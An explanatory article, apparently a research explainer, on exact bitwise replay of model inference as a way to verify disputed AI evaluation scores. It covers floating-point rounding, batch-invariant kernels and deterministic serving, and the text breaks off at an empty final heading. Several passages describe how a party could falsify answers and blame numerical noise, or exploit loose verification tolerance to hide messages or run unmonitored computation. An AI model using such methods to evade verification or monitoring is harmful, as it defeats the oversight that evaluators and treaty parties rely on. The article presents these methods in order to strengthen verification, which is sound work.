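# Exact replay of model inference as a check on disputed AI evaluation results

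## What would replaying a disputed AI evaluation show?

Exact replay is a proposed method for checking the reported result of an AI evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation run is one execution of such a test, from the prompts through the model's outputs to the score. The evaluator carries out the original run and reports its result. In a replay, a second party, the verifier, executes the recorded run again from the same inputs and settings and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. The replay is exact if the verifier accepts only outputs that are bitwise identical to the recorded ones, meaning that every bit of the stored numbers matches, with no tolerance for rounding differences.

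Exact replay is meant for parties who have reason to doubt each other. Governments now test models from rival countries and publish the results. Tampering, reporting only the convenient runs, or a mistake can skew a published score, so that it misstates what the agreed test would have shown. Skewing is hard to prove with language models because the same model often answers the same prompt differently, partly by design and partly because processors round long sums in varying ways. An evaluator can therefore blame a discrepancy on this variation.

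### A US test of a Chinese model

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough hardware could run the model. On 1 May CAISI reported that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

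DeepSeek's own figures were more favorable. CAISI read them as placing the model about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, both about two months old at the time. The text of DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), claims slightly less, describing a lag of about three to six months on reasoning.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro, DeepSeek's figure | V4 Pro, CAISI's figure | Opus 4.6, DeepSeek's figure | Opus 4.6, CAISI's figure |
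|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90.1% | 90% | 91.3% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 80.6% | 74% | 80.8% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | none | 44% | none | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | none | 46% | none | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | none | 32%, estimated from a subset | none | 46% |

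Much of the disagreement comes from the lower rows, which DeepSeek's report does not cover. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on the results. But PortBench is CAISI's own benchmark and is not public, so DeepSeek cannot run it on its own to check the result.

The SWE-Bench row is harder to interpret because both sides report a score for a test of the same name. DeepSeek used an in-house framework with a command line and a file editor, and allowed 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context. CAISI used a different agent program and a budget of 500,000 "weighted" tokens, a total in which input counts for less than output. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for such reasons. But Opus 4.6 scores about two points lower in CAISI's results than in DeepSeek's, while V4 Pro scores more than six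 points lower. The larger drop could be due to chance or to V4 Pro needing a longer budget, and a suspicious reader might suspect tampering. Neither document alleges tampering, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

CAISI derived the eight-month lag from the model's outputs in several steps. It fitted a statistical model from educational testing, in which an AI model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). The fit covered 16 benchmarks and 35 AI models and gave V4 Pro 800 points and Opus 4.6 999, where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. CAISI then compared such scores with release dates to estimate the lag.

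CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on rented H200 and B200 GPUs, two generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips, instead of sending its questions to DeepSeek's servers. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and, to rule out errors in the set-up, checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

CAISI worked in much the same way two months later for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July. It downloaded the weights of this model, also Chinese, and served them on H200, B200 and B300 GPUs. It chose the FP8 version, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because the developer, Z.ai, seemed to serve that version to its own users. This time the check covered two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026. CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Later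 that month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed a third Chinese model together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### From a question to a score

A single GPQA-Diamond question shows what there is to replay. The benchmark has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists and hard for non-specialists. UK AISI makes Inspect, the software CAISI used to test models working with tools. UK AISI's guide divides an Inspect evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and a plain multiple-choice question has all three.

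The dataset holds the question and the letter of the correct answer. The solver adds instructions to the question and sends both to the model. The wording of those instructions can change the score. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

Software then splits the prompt into tokens, the words or parts of words that make up a language model's input and output. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a phase called prefill. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses to draw on that token when processing later ones. The server stores these keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

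At the end of prefill the model has produced its logits for the next position: one score for every token in its vocabulary, which often runs to more than a hundred thousand entries. A sampler turns the logits z into probabilities,

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T),

where T, the temperature, sets how much chance the less likely tokens get. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the temperature in DeepSeek's own knowledge and reasoning tests, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9%. The sampler takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random generator and picks the first token if the number is below 0.67, the second if it is below 0.91, and otherwise the third. A starting number, the seed, fixes the generator's whole sequence.

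In decode, which comes next, the chosen token joins the text. The model computes keys and values for that token alone, takes the rest from the KV cache, and produces new logits for the next draw. This repeats until the model emits a marker that ends its answer. DeepSeek allowed 384,000 tokens of context in the "Max" mode behind its headline figures, so a one-letter answer may follow a very long chain of draws. Because each token is input to all the later ones, a different token near the start may change the reasoning that follows, and perhaps the answer.

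The scorer finds the letter in the finished answer, compares it with the answer key and records right or wrong. This reduces all the numbers computed for an answer to one bit. The score is the share of right answers.

### What the replay compares

A verifier could compare the finished texts, the tokens or the logits. Comparing logits is the strictest check, and *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise standard for it. The paper defines an inference system as deterministic if, for a fixed model, deployment configuration, prompt and initial sampler state, every execution gives bitwise-identical logits at each output position. "Deployment configuration" covers everything in the hardware, software and number formats that affects the values. If the logits agree and the samplers start in the same state, the tokens must agree too. But two runs can also produce the same tokens from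 slightly different logits. In the three-token example, a first probability of 0.666 instead of 0.665 would change the choice in only about one draw in a thousand.

A bitwise match requires every bit to be identical. When most computers add 0.1 and 0.2 in the usual 64-bit format, they get 0.30000000000000004, which differs from 0.3 in its last few bits. A difference that small rarely matters in scientific work, but it is a mismatch under exact replay.

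Suppose that DeepSeek disputed CAISI's 90% on GPQA-Diamond, or what CAISI makes of it. The parties would have to keep three claims apart.

A replay tests whether the recorded outputs came from the stated model under the stated settings. If someone had edited an answer, swapped in weaker weights or lowered the token limit without saying so, the replayed outputs should differ from the recorded ones.

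To check that the score follows from the outputs, a verifier marks the outputs again. For multiple-choice questions, this takes only the model's answers and the answer key, with no GPU. Marking is less simple for FrontierScience, another benchmark in CAISI's set, because a second language model grades its short written answers. The grader's verdicts are themselves model outputs, so a verifier who doubts them has to replay the grader's run too.

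A replay can't show whether the test was fair, because it takes the choice of benchmarks, prompts, tools and budgets as given. It would therefore leave most of the dispute over the eight months unresolved. It would also miss an honest mistake in the set-up. As Qin and colleagues point out, a system can be perfectly deterministic and still compute something other than what the model's designers intended. A server with the wrong settings, for example, gives the same wrong logits every time. An exact replay of CAISI's run would repeat that sort of error, though CAISI's check against DeepSeek's published score can catch it.

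### Matching scores and matching bits

A matching score, though, is weak evidence of where the outputs came from. The results table in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment gives GPQA-Diamond scores of 90.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 90.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 91.4% for GLM-5.2, each with an uncertainty of about two points. On 198 questions, those scores correspond to 179, 180 and 181 right answers. The differences are so small that a verifier who knew only the score could not tell which of the three companies' models had taken the test. The score also doesn't show which questions the model got right, and there are more than 10^26 ways to get 179 out of 198.

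Smaller changes to a model are even harder to detect from outside. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and leaves most of its abilities intact. They generated thousands of answers from four open models and from compressed versions of each, then trained classifiers to tell the original's text from the compressed version's. Accuracy stayed between 48.7 and 51.7%, no better than chance, although classifiers of this kind can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. CAISI's agreement with Z.ai's published scores was meant to show that the FP8 weights did about as well as the full ones, and the small effect of quantisation suited that purpose. But if scores barely change when the weights do, matching scores can't show that the weights are the same.

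The low-order bits of the logits do change, and Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, treats the accumulated rounding errors as a fingerprint of the hardware and software that produced an output. He considers a case where rival nations have agreed to restrain AI development and one party cheats wherever it expects to go undetected. If the verifier has to accept approximate matches, that party can exploit the tolerance to hide messages in its choice of outputs or run extra computation on a machine that is supposed to be monitored. Once the verifier knows the conditions of the original run and can require every bit to match, the check becomes pass or fail.

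Requiring an exact match also means that an honest run can fail the test if it uses a different type of GPU or a different version of the software. CAISI could compare its GPQA-Diamond score with DeepSeek's without knowing anything about DeepSeek's servers, but it would have needed a detailed record of them for a bitwise comparison.

### Why an inspectorate would want it

CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two governments with the most at stake in the comparison, and DeepSeek's figures are for its own model. An international inspectorate might not solve this problem, because its inspectors would also come from particular countries. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an agreement, treating well-resourced states as the likely cheats.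 They observe that outside evaluations depend almost entirely on trusting developers not to act as adversaries, and they judge that self-reported results alone give very little confidence.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest that rivals who would not trust each other's staff might jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that runs the tests with direct access to a model's weights. Such an agent could run far more tests than a human team. But the rivals would still have reason for suspicion, because somebody trained the agent, and it might favour one side or make mistakes that nobody notices. Scher and Thiergart say the idea depends on whether such systems can be competent, trustworthy and robust against attack. Replay requires less trust in the evaluator, human or machine. A verifier with the record of the run, access to the weights and a machine it trusts can check the outputs without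 judging whether the evaluator is honest.

The two authors list partial re-running as one way to authenticate a model evaluation. A verifier repeats some of the reported tests and checks for the same results. They say that most of the mechanisms they survey still need years of research and development. Exact replay is a stricter version of partial re-running, and it too is a proposal with no established place in treaty practice. For the Chinese models, CAISI reports only that it reproduced scores.

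## Why does the same model answer the same prompt differently?

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the sampler draws tokens at random. An evaluator can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the sampler always take the token with the highest logit. This method, greedy decoding, should give one answer per prompt, but on a busy server it often doesn't. The remaining variation comes from rounding, combined with how the server shares its GPUs among many requests.

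### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits. It stores 1000 as 1.00 × 10³, and the next number it can store is 1010. If it adds 4 to 1000, the exact sum is 1004, which it rounds back to 1000. Adding another 4 changes nothing either:

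(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000.

If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and then it rounds 1008 up:

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010.

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the way numbers are grouped can change their sum. The machine rounds after each addition, so two groupings can give different answers even when it follows its rounding rule correctly both times, and both answers may be inexact.

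Language models often run in coarse number formats. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added together first, but 1 if they are added to 1 one at a time. In the 32-bit format FP32, which has 16 more binary digits of precision, both orders give exactly the same result for these three numbers, though not for every sum.

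Longer sums have more possible results, depending on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model computes its logits through many layers of matrix multiplication, and each entry in a resulting matrix is a sum of products, often thousands of them. An operation that combines many numbers into one, like this sum, is called a reduction. The order in which a reduction adds its numbers can change the last bits of the logits.

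### How a rounding error changes the text

These errors usually have no visible effect, because the highest logit is well ahead of the second. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often they change the top-ranked next token. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on fixed texts, first one at a time and then in groups of 32, and compared the results at 32,640 positions. In the 16-bit format FP16, the top-ranked token changed at 62 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only about 4% of positions overall. In a separate comparison of formats, BF16, whose steps are eight times as coarse as FP16's, gave 320 changes and FP32 gave none.

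Yuan and colleagues show one such near tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, with different hardware or batch settings, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, however small its lead, so the first run continued with "know" and the second with "have", and the texts diverged from there.

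The two most likely tokens can even tie. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on 100 mathematics prompts and found that a 1.1-billion-parameter model's outputs diverged on 59. In 30 of those cases, the top two BF16 logits were exactly equal at the point measured.

At a rate of 0.19% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have about an 85% chance of containing at least one flip, if flips were independent and equally likely at every token. Image classifiers are less exposed because they make one decision per picture, while a language model makes thousands in a row. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) reports that image models run on 75 combinations of hardware gave up to 26 different outputs for the same picture, yet the label rarely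 changed.

### Atomic additions

Rounding makes two runs differ only if the order of addition changes, since a machine that always added in the same order would always round the same way. The order may change because of a race between the GPU's cores.

Suppose a GPU has to add up 100 numbers, each held by a different core. Each core can add its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready, using an operation called an atomic addition. The hardware guarantees that every number is added exactly once, but the order depends on when each core finishes. That timing can vary with memory traffic, clock speed and even the temperature of the chip. The same program with the same inputs may therefore produce different bits, which means it lacks run-to-run determinism.

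Researchers have often blamed such races for the variation in language models. Thinking Machines disputed this, because a language model's forward pass (the computation from tokens through all the layers to the logits) normally contains no atomic additions. Often there are enough separate sums to give each core a whole one, so the cores have nothing to combine. When there are too few, a kernel (the program that performs one operation on a GPU) can split a sum of 100 numbers, for example, into five sums of 20 and add the subtotals in a fixed order. This is nearly as fast as a race. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was bitwise identical.

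Cankaya tested models from five families on two common inference programs, with no special settings for determinism. When hardware, software and batch size were fixed, repeated runs matched in every bit, except for some models whose weights had been compressed to integers. He traced the exception to kernels that use atomic additions when unpacking the integers. One compressed version of Qwen3-8B gave results that varied between runs with one kernel and identical results with another.

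In 2023, Schlögl and colleagues ran one image model 33 times on the same GPU with the same input and got four different outputs. The framework they tested timed several algorithms before the first inference and kept the fastest, so a momentary delay could change which algorithm it used. Current language-model servers are usually deterministic from run to run, but this needs to be checked for each piece of software.

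### Batches and server load

A server usually collects several requests into a batch and sends them through the GPU together, which makes better use of the hardware. The fastest way to do the additions depends on the shape of the batch. Each core can compute a whole sum when there are many requests, but with only a few, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores.

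On a machine that rounds each sum to three significant digits, batch size can change the result. In a large batch, one core adds 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right and gets 1000. In a small batch, one core holds the 1000 while another adds 4 and 4, and the combined total rounds to 1010. Each method gives the same answer every time it runs, so the kernel has run-to-run determinism. But it is not batch invariant, because the result for one request depends on how many others the server processes with it.

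Thinking Machines demonstrated this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669 per entry, and the difference was the same each time. It was so large because each entry was a sum of 4,096 products, some of them close to a million.

When someone sends a prompt to a shared server, the answer can change with the batch size, which depends on other traffic that they can't see or control. Thinking Machines concluded that this variation in batch size is the main reason almost all hosted language models give varying answers at temperature 0. The same problem applies to servers without GPUs.

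The text of the other requests usually doesn't affect the output. Cankaya changed the text of the neighbouring requests while keeping their number fixed, and the first request's output stayed the same. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note a possible exception in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts". If a server limits how many tokens each expert may take, tokens from other requests can affect which experts a given token reaches.

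In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how traffic affects a model's answers. They gave Qwen3-8B the same 200 mathematics problems twice with greedy decoding and counted how many answers changed between right and wrong. Sixteen changed with 64 requests in progress at once, and four changed when they sent the requests one at a time. Because they used a hosted service, those four changes may have come from other customers' requests or from the system itself.

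The effect of batch size can also disappear by chance at particular text lengths and batch sizes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, on one GPU in BF16, texts of 512 tokens gave identical results at every batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of the positions, while a batch of 32 changed none. An evaluator who tested a server only at 512 tokens could honestly report that it was deterministic, while a verifier who sent it shorter prompts would find that its results varied with batch size.

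### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines also sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct. Only eight texts split off there, so most of the 80 versions must have come from later near ties. When Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 texts were identical, which is strong evidence that batch size had caused the differences.

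Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, repeated a smaller test of this kind five times per model, sending one prompt in batches of different sizes. Qwen3-8B, which has no experts, produced the same text every time. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, produced two different texts, and gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture-of-experts model, produced 3.8 on average. A rounding error might change which expert processes a token as well as which word the model picks, but Verma did not record which experts the models used. The models also differ in too many other ways for the test to show whether expert selection explains the difference in results.

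### How far the scores move

Runs that produce different text can still get the same score. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). Two of the models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on two mathematics tests.

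| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points and the 9.15-point swing amounts to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score moved by about one point, even though nearly all its answers differed somewhere in the text. Not all 12 configurations reflect server load, since some changed the hardware, but batch size alone was enough to move the AIME'24 score. With the type and number of GPUs fixed, the first model's standard deviation across the three batch sizes was between 3.3 and 13.5 points in BF16. Yuan and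 colleagues did not test models above 70 billion parameters.

Scores change less than texts partly because gains and losses cancel out. In one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons on 200 problems, an unchanged Qwen3-8B had nine answers go from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, a net loss of 1.5 points. Verma found a similar balance when he switched on and off prefix caching, which reuses the KV cache when several prompts begin with the same text. On school mathematics problems, the switch changed the text of 34 to 47% of answers in three models, but average accuracy moved by less than a point. Between 1 and 2% of answers went from right to wrong, and about as many went the other way. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports that changing only the batch shape altered five or six of 225 multiple-choice answers and moved the total score by at most three.

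Results vary more for agents that use tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. With one agent program, Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. Across all their configurations, including some with random sampling, the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks passed in one run and failed in the other when run twice at temperature 0. Rounding can't explain all of this variation, because an agent also reacts to its tools, and a command that times out in one run may finish in the next.

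DeepSeek's and CAISI's scores for V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified differ by 6.6 points, slightly more than the widest of those ranges. Two single runs usually differ by less than the best and worst of ten, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could explain part of it.

Some hosted models are much steadier. Chen, Qian and Wang (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested three of them on choosing and filling in function calls. At temperature 0, only 0.7 to 2.7% of the items ever changed between right and wrong, perhaps partly because the required answers are short. Evaluators therefore have to measure the noise for the model, server and test in question rather than assume a standard amount.

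### The excuse

Suppose an evaluator wants to make a rival's model look slightly worse. It runs the model honestly on 200 problems, then changes three right answers to wrong ones, which lowers the reported score by 1.5 points. A verifier runs the test again and finds that some answers don't match. Karvonen and colleagues describe two explanations the verifier has to weigh. Either the evaluator followed the agreed specification and the differences are harmless numerical noise, or it departed from the specification.

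Xu and colleagues' figures show how hard it would be to detect a few falsified answers. In their test, 16 of 200 verdicts changed with no tampering. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the net effect on the score would have a standard deviation of √16 = 4 problems, or two percentage points. Three altered answers would shift the score by less than that. The evaluator could blame a busy server, and the verifier couldn't distinguish the three false answers from the harmless mismatches. An innocent evaluator is also worse off, because it can't prove that its own mismatches are harmless.

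Noise can explain only some discrepancies. It tends to move scores in both directions, while someone who tampers for a purpose moves them in one. Twelve altered answers would move the score by three standard deviations, and repeated runs would make a lasting bias easier to see. But a careful cheat can stay below whatever threshold the verifier sets. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) argues that approximate checks in general have this weakness, because a fabricated record within the accepted tolerance passes every challenge, and a stricter measure of similarity only changes what the fabricator has to match.

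An evaluator could also pass off a choice of settings as noise. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared programs for running the same models and found that one of them, Ollama, penalised repeated words by default. Turning the penalty off raised one model's score on school mathematics problems by 11.67 points. A verifier who saw only the two scores might not know that the penalty, rather than rounding, caused the difference.

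Cankaya calls this cover "plausible deniability". It would be hard to remove if the variation came mainly from atomic additions, because nobody could recreate the order in which the cores finished. But a server can record the batch size, and a verifier can then use the same one.

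## How do batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of server load?

A verifier who wants to copy a busy server's batch sizes needs a long record of them, because the batch can change with every token. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how servers admit new requests and drop finished ones between passes through the model. Batch-invariant kernels make the record of batch sizes unnecessary by adding each request's numbers in the same order whatever else the server is doing.

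Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, define the requirement formally. Let K(B) be a kernel's output for a batch B, and suppose that the same request is at position i in batch B and at position j in batch B′. The kernel is batch invariant if

K(B)_i = K(B′)_j

in every bit, for every request and every pair of batches that contain it. The second batch may be larger, hold different neighbours or list them in another order, but the hardware and software stay the same.

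Thinking Machines points out that a kernel can meet this definition even if its order of addition depends on how many numbers a request has to add, as long as the order doesn't depend on the batch size. Most operations in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, treat each number separately and need no change. The three that involve reductions are RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

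### RMSNorm

Inside the model, a row of numbers, often several thousand, represents each token. RMSNorm rescales the row to keep its numbers at a steady size from layer to layer. For a row x_1, …, x_d and learned weights w_1, …, w_d, it computes

y_i = w_i x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d).

The reduction is a sum of squares over each row. A fast kernel computes each row's sum on one core when the batch is large but splits it among several cores when the batch is small, so the order of addition depends on the batch size.

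The simplest invariant kernel always processes each row on a single core. Some cores then sit idle when the batch is small, which Thinking Machines considers acceptable because a small batch finishes quickly anyway. A kernel could instead split every row the same way at every batch size, but this adds unnecessary steps when the batch is large. Both choices lose some speed because the kernel can no longer adapt to the load.

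### Matrix multiplication

Most of a model's arithmetic is multiplying the tokens' rows by weight matrices. Each entry in the result is a sum of K products, where K is the length of a row. A kernel usually cuts the result into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one core, which computes every sum in that tile from start to finish.

When each core computes one tile of the result, some cores sit idle if there are too few tiles. In an example from Thinking Machines, a 1,024 by 1,024 result cut into 128 by 128 tiles provides work for only 64 cores, which is too few to fill the GPU. Fast libraries then divide the K products that add up to each entry among several cores and add the subtotals, a method called split-K. The number of rows in the result depends on the number of tokens in the batch, so the server's load affects whether the library splits the sums.

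The order of addition can also change without any splitting. GPUs have units called tensor cores that multiply small blocks of numbers with a single instruction. Different instructions handle different block sizes and may add the products in different orders. An instruction built for 256 rows would waste most of its work on a batch of 32, so a fast library switches to a smaller instruction. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores at all.

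The batch-invariant matrix multiplication kernel from Thinking Machines uses one tile size and one tensor-core instruction for all shapes, and never splits the work along the summed dimension. The loss of speed is tolerable because splitting helps most when the output matrix has few rows and few columns, and in a language model it usually has many columns.

Kernel settings can still differ between layers. In the inference engine that Qin and colleagues built, tile sizes can depend on the dimensions of a layer's weights, which never change, but not on the batch. The engine also does not run a kernel for which it has no fixed configuration, so it cannot choose an algorithm by timing the alternatives. Choosing that way made Schlögl and colleagues' image model vary between runs.

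### Attention

Attention lets a token draw on earlier ones. The model computes a third list of numbers for the token, its query, and compares it with the keys of the tokens up to that point. It turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values. Both of these steps sum over the tokens, so the sums get longer as the text grows.

The server may process the 1,000th token of a text in prefill, together with the rest of the text, or produce it in decode, with the 999 earlier tokens in the KV cache. The reduction has to follow the same order in both cases.

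Some kernels break this rule by handling cached and new tokens separately. Thinking Machines gives the example of a kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. The cached tokens take up three blocks, the last half full, and the new ones take up two, for a total of five. If all 128 tokens were new, they would fill four blocks, and the kernel would group the additions differently. The solution is to write the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so that it always reads one continuous sequence with the same layout.

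Splitting a sum among cores is harder to avoid in attention than in the other two operations. In decode, each request usually contributes a single query at a time, so a few requests with long texts would leave most of the GPU idle while a few cores computed very long sums. Fast kernels therefore divide the cached tokens among several cores, a method called split-KV.

One of the kernels that Bao and colleagues examined shows how load affects the result. It divides the cache into pages, or small blocks of tokens, and calculates the number of splits from the batch. If the requests average at least 32 pages each, the code aims for 528 pieces of work, counts eight pieces per request before any splitting, and gives each request as many splits as it needs to reach the target, up to 64. A request on its own therefore gets 64 splits, a request in a batch of 16 gets five, and a request in a batch of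 66 gets one. The number also depends on the length of the other requests. If they are short enough to bring the average below 32 pages, the target drops to 264, and a request in a batch of 16 gets three splits instead of five.

Suppose a request has 1,000 tokens in its cache. If the kernel uses four splits at the current load, each core handles 250 consecutive tokens. On a busier server, the kernel might use two splits of 500, which would produce different subtotals and perhaps a different rounded result.

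Thinking Machines fixes the size of each split instead of the number of splits. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always form splits of 256, 256, 256 and 232. Four idle cores can process them at the same time, or one core can process them in turn. The subtotals are the same either way, and the kernel combines them in the same order.

The kernel has to fix the size of its splits rather than their number, because the server can also vary how much of a request it processes at once. Suppose the server processes the 1,000th token in a stretch of prompt that ends at token 2,000. Four equal splits would then be 500 tokens long, and the sum for the 1,000th token would break only at 500. With a fixed size of 256, the sum still breaks at 256, 512 and 768. A kernel that always uses a single split is an exception because it has no boundaries to move.

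### From a code release to server software

Thinking Machines published its kernels in September 2025, with a demonstration on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. Bao and colleagues count only four replaced operators in this first release. The fixed-size splits for attention needed further changes that Thinking Machines had not yet released.

Later that month, LMSYS announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another open-source serving program. According to *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, LMSYS took the mode's matrix multiplication and some smaller kernels from Thinking Machines and adapted three existing attention libraries. Two, FlashInfer and Triton, use a fixed split size, while FlashAttention 3 uses a single split.

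LMSYS also had to change how SGLang divides long prompts. SGLang processes prompts in chunks to limit the work in each pass, and it normally fills each chunk as far as it can. LMSYS gives the example of two prompts of 6,000 tokens, a chunk limit of 8,192 and a split size of 2,048. The first chunk would hold the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so it would cut the second prompt's second split after 144 tokens. The position of that cut depends on the length of another user's prompt. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of 2,048, so the first chunk takes one full split of the second prompt and leaves the rest for later.

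At launch, the mode supported only dense models, which have no separate experts, and was deterministic only on one or two GPUs. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes a mixture-of-experts model among its examples.

vLLM operators can turn on a similar mode with a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as a beta feature, but lists dozens of models that vLLM's developers have checked, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The mode at first required Nvidia's H- or B-series GPUs, but now also runs on some older Nvidia chips and on AMD and Intel hardware. A separate version of vLLM supports it on two generations of Ascend chips.

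On some Nvidia GPUs, vLLM now varies the tile settings for matrix multiplication with the batch size. The results can still be batch-invariant, because a tile's height and width determine which core computes an entry, and the entry's bits stay the same if equivalent instructions still process its products in the same order. The documentation does not explain how vLLM ensures this.

Much of the demand for these modes comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which one program generates a model's answers and another recalculates the probability of each token to update the weights. If the two programs round differently, training uses slightly wrong probabilities. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how developers reused the batch-invariant kernels in a training program and checked every kernel call in the forward pass to make sure both programs gave identical bits.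 AI companies therefore have reason to maintain such kernels even if no inspectorate asks for them.

*LLM-42* (2026) objects that developers have to maintain a second set of kernels solely for determinism, and that a single request that needs determinism forces the whole batch through the slower kernels. The second problem matters less to an evaluator such as CAISI, which can reserve its rented GPUs for the test.

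New kernels can also make results depend on server load again. AI agents now write GPU kernels, and developers usually test these kernels for speed and approximate correctness. A kernel can pass both tests without being batch invariant. Bao and colleagues examined 131 published kernels written by AI agents. Batch size was relevant to 83, and 19 of those gave results that depended on the batch.

They then added two checks to the agents' work. One searches the code for settings that depend on the batch, such as the number of splits. The other runs the same request in different batches and compares the outputs bit by bit. In their experiments, the share of invariant kernels rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, so about one in twelve still failed. A verifier therefore can't assume that a kernel is invariant just because its author intended it to be.

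### DeepSeek's own kernels

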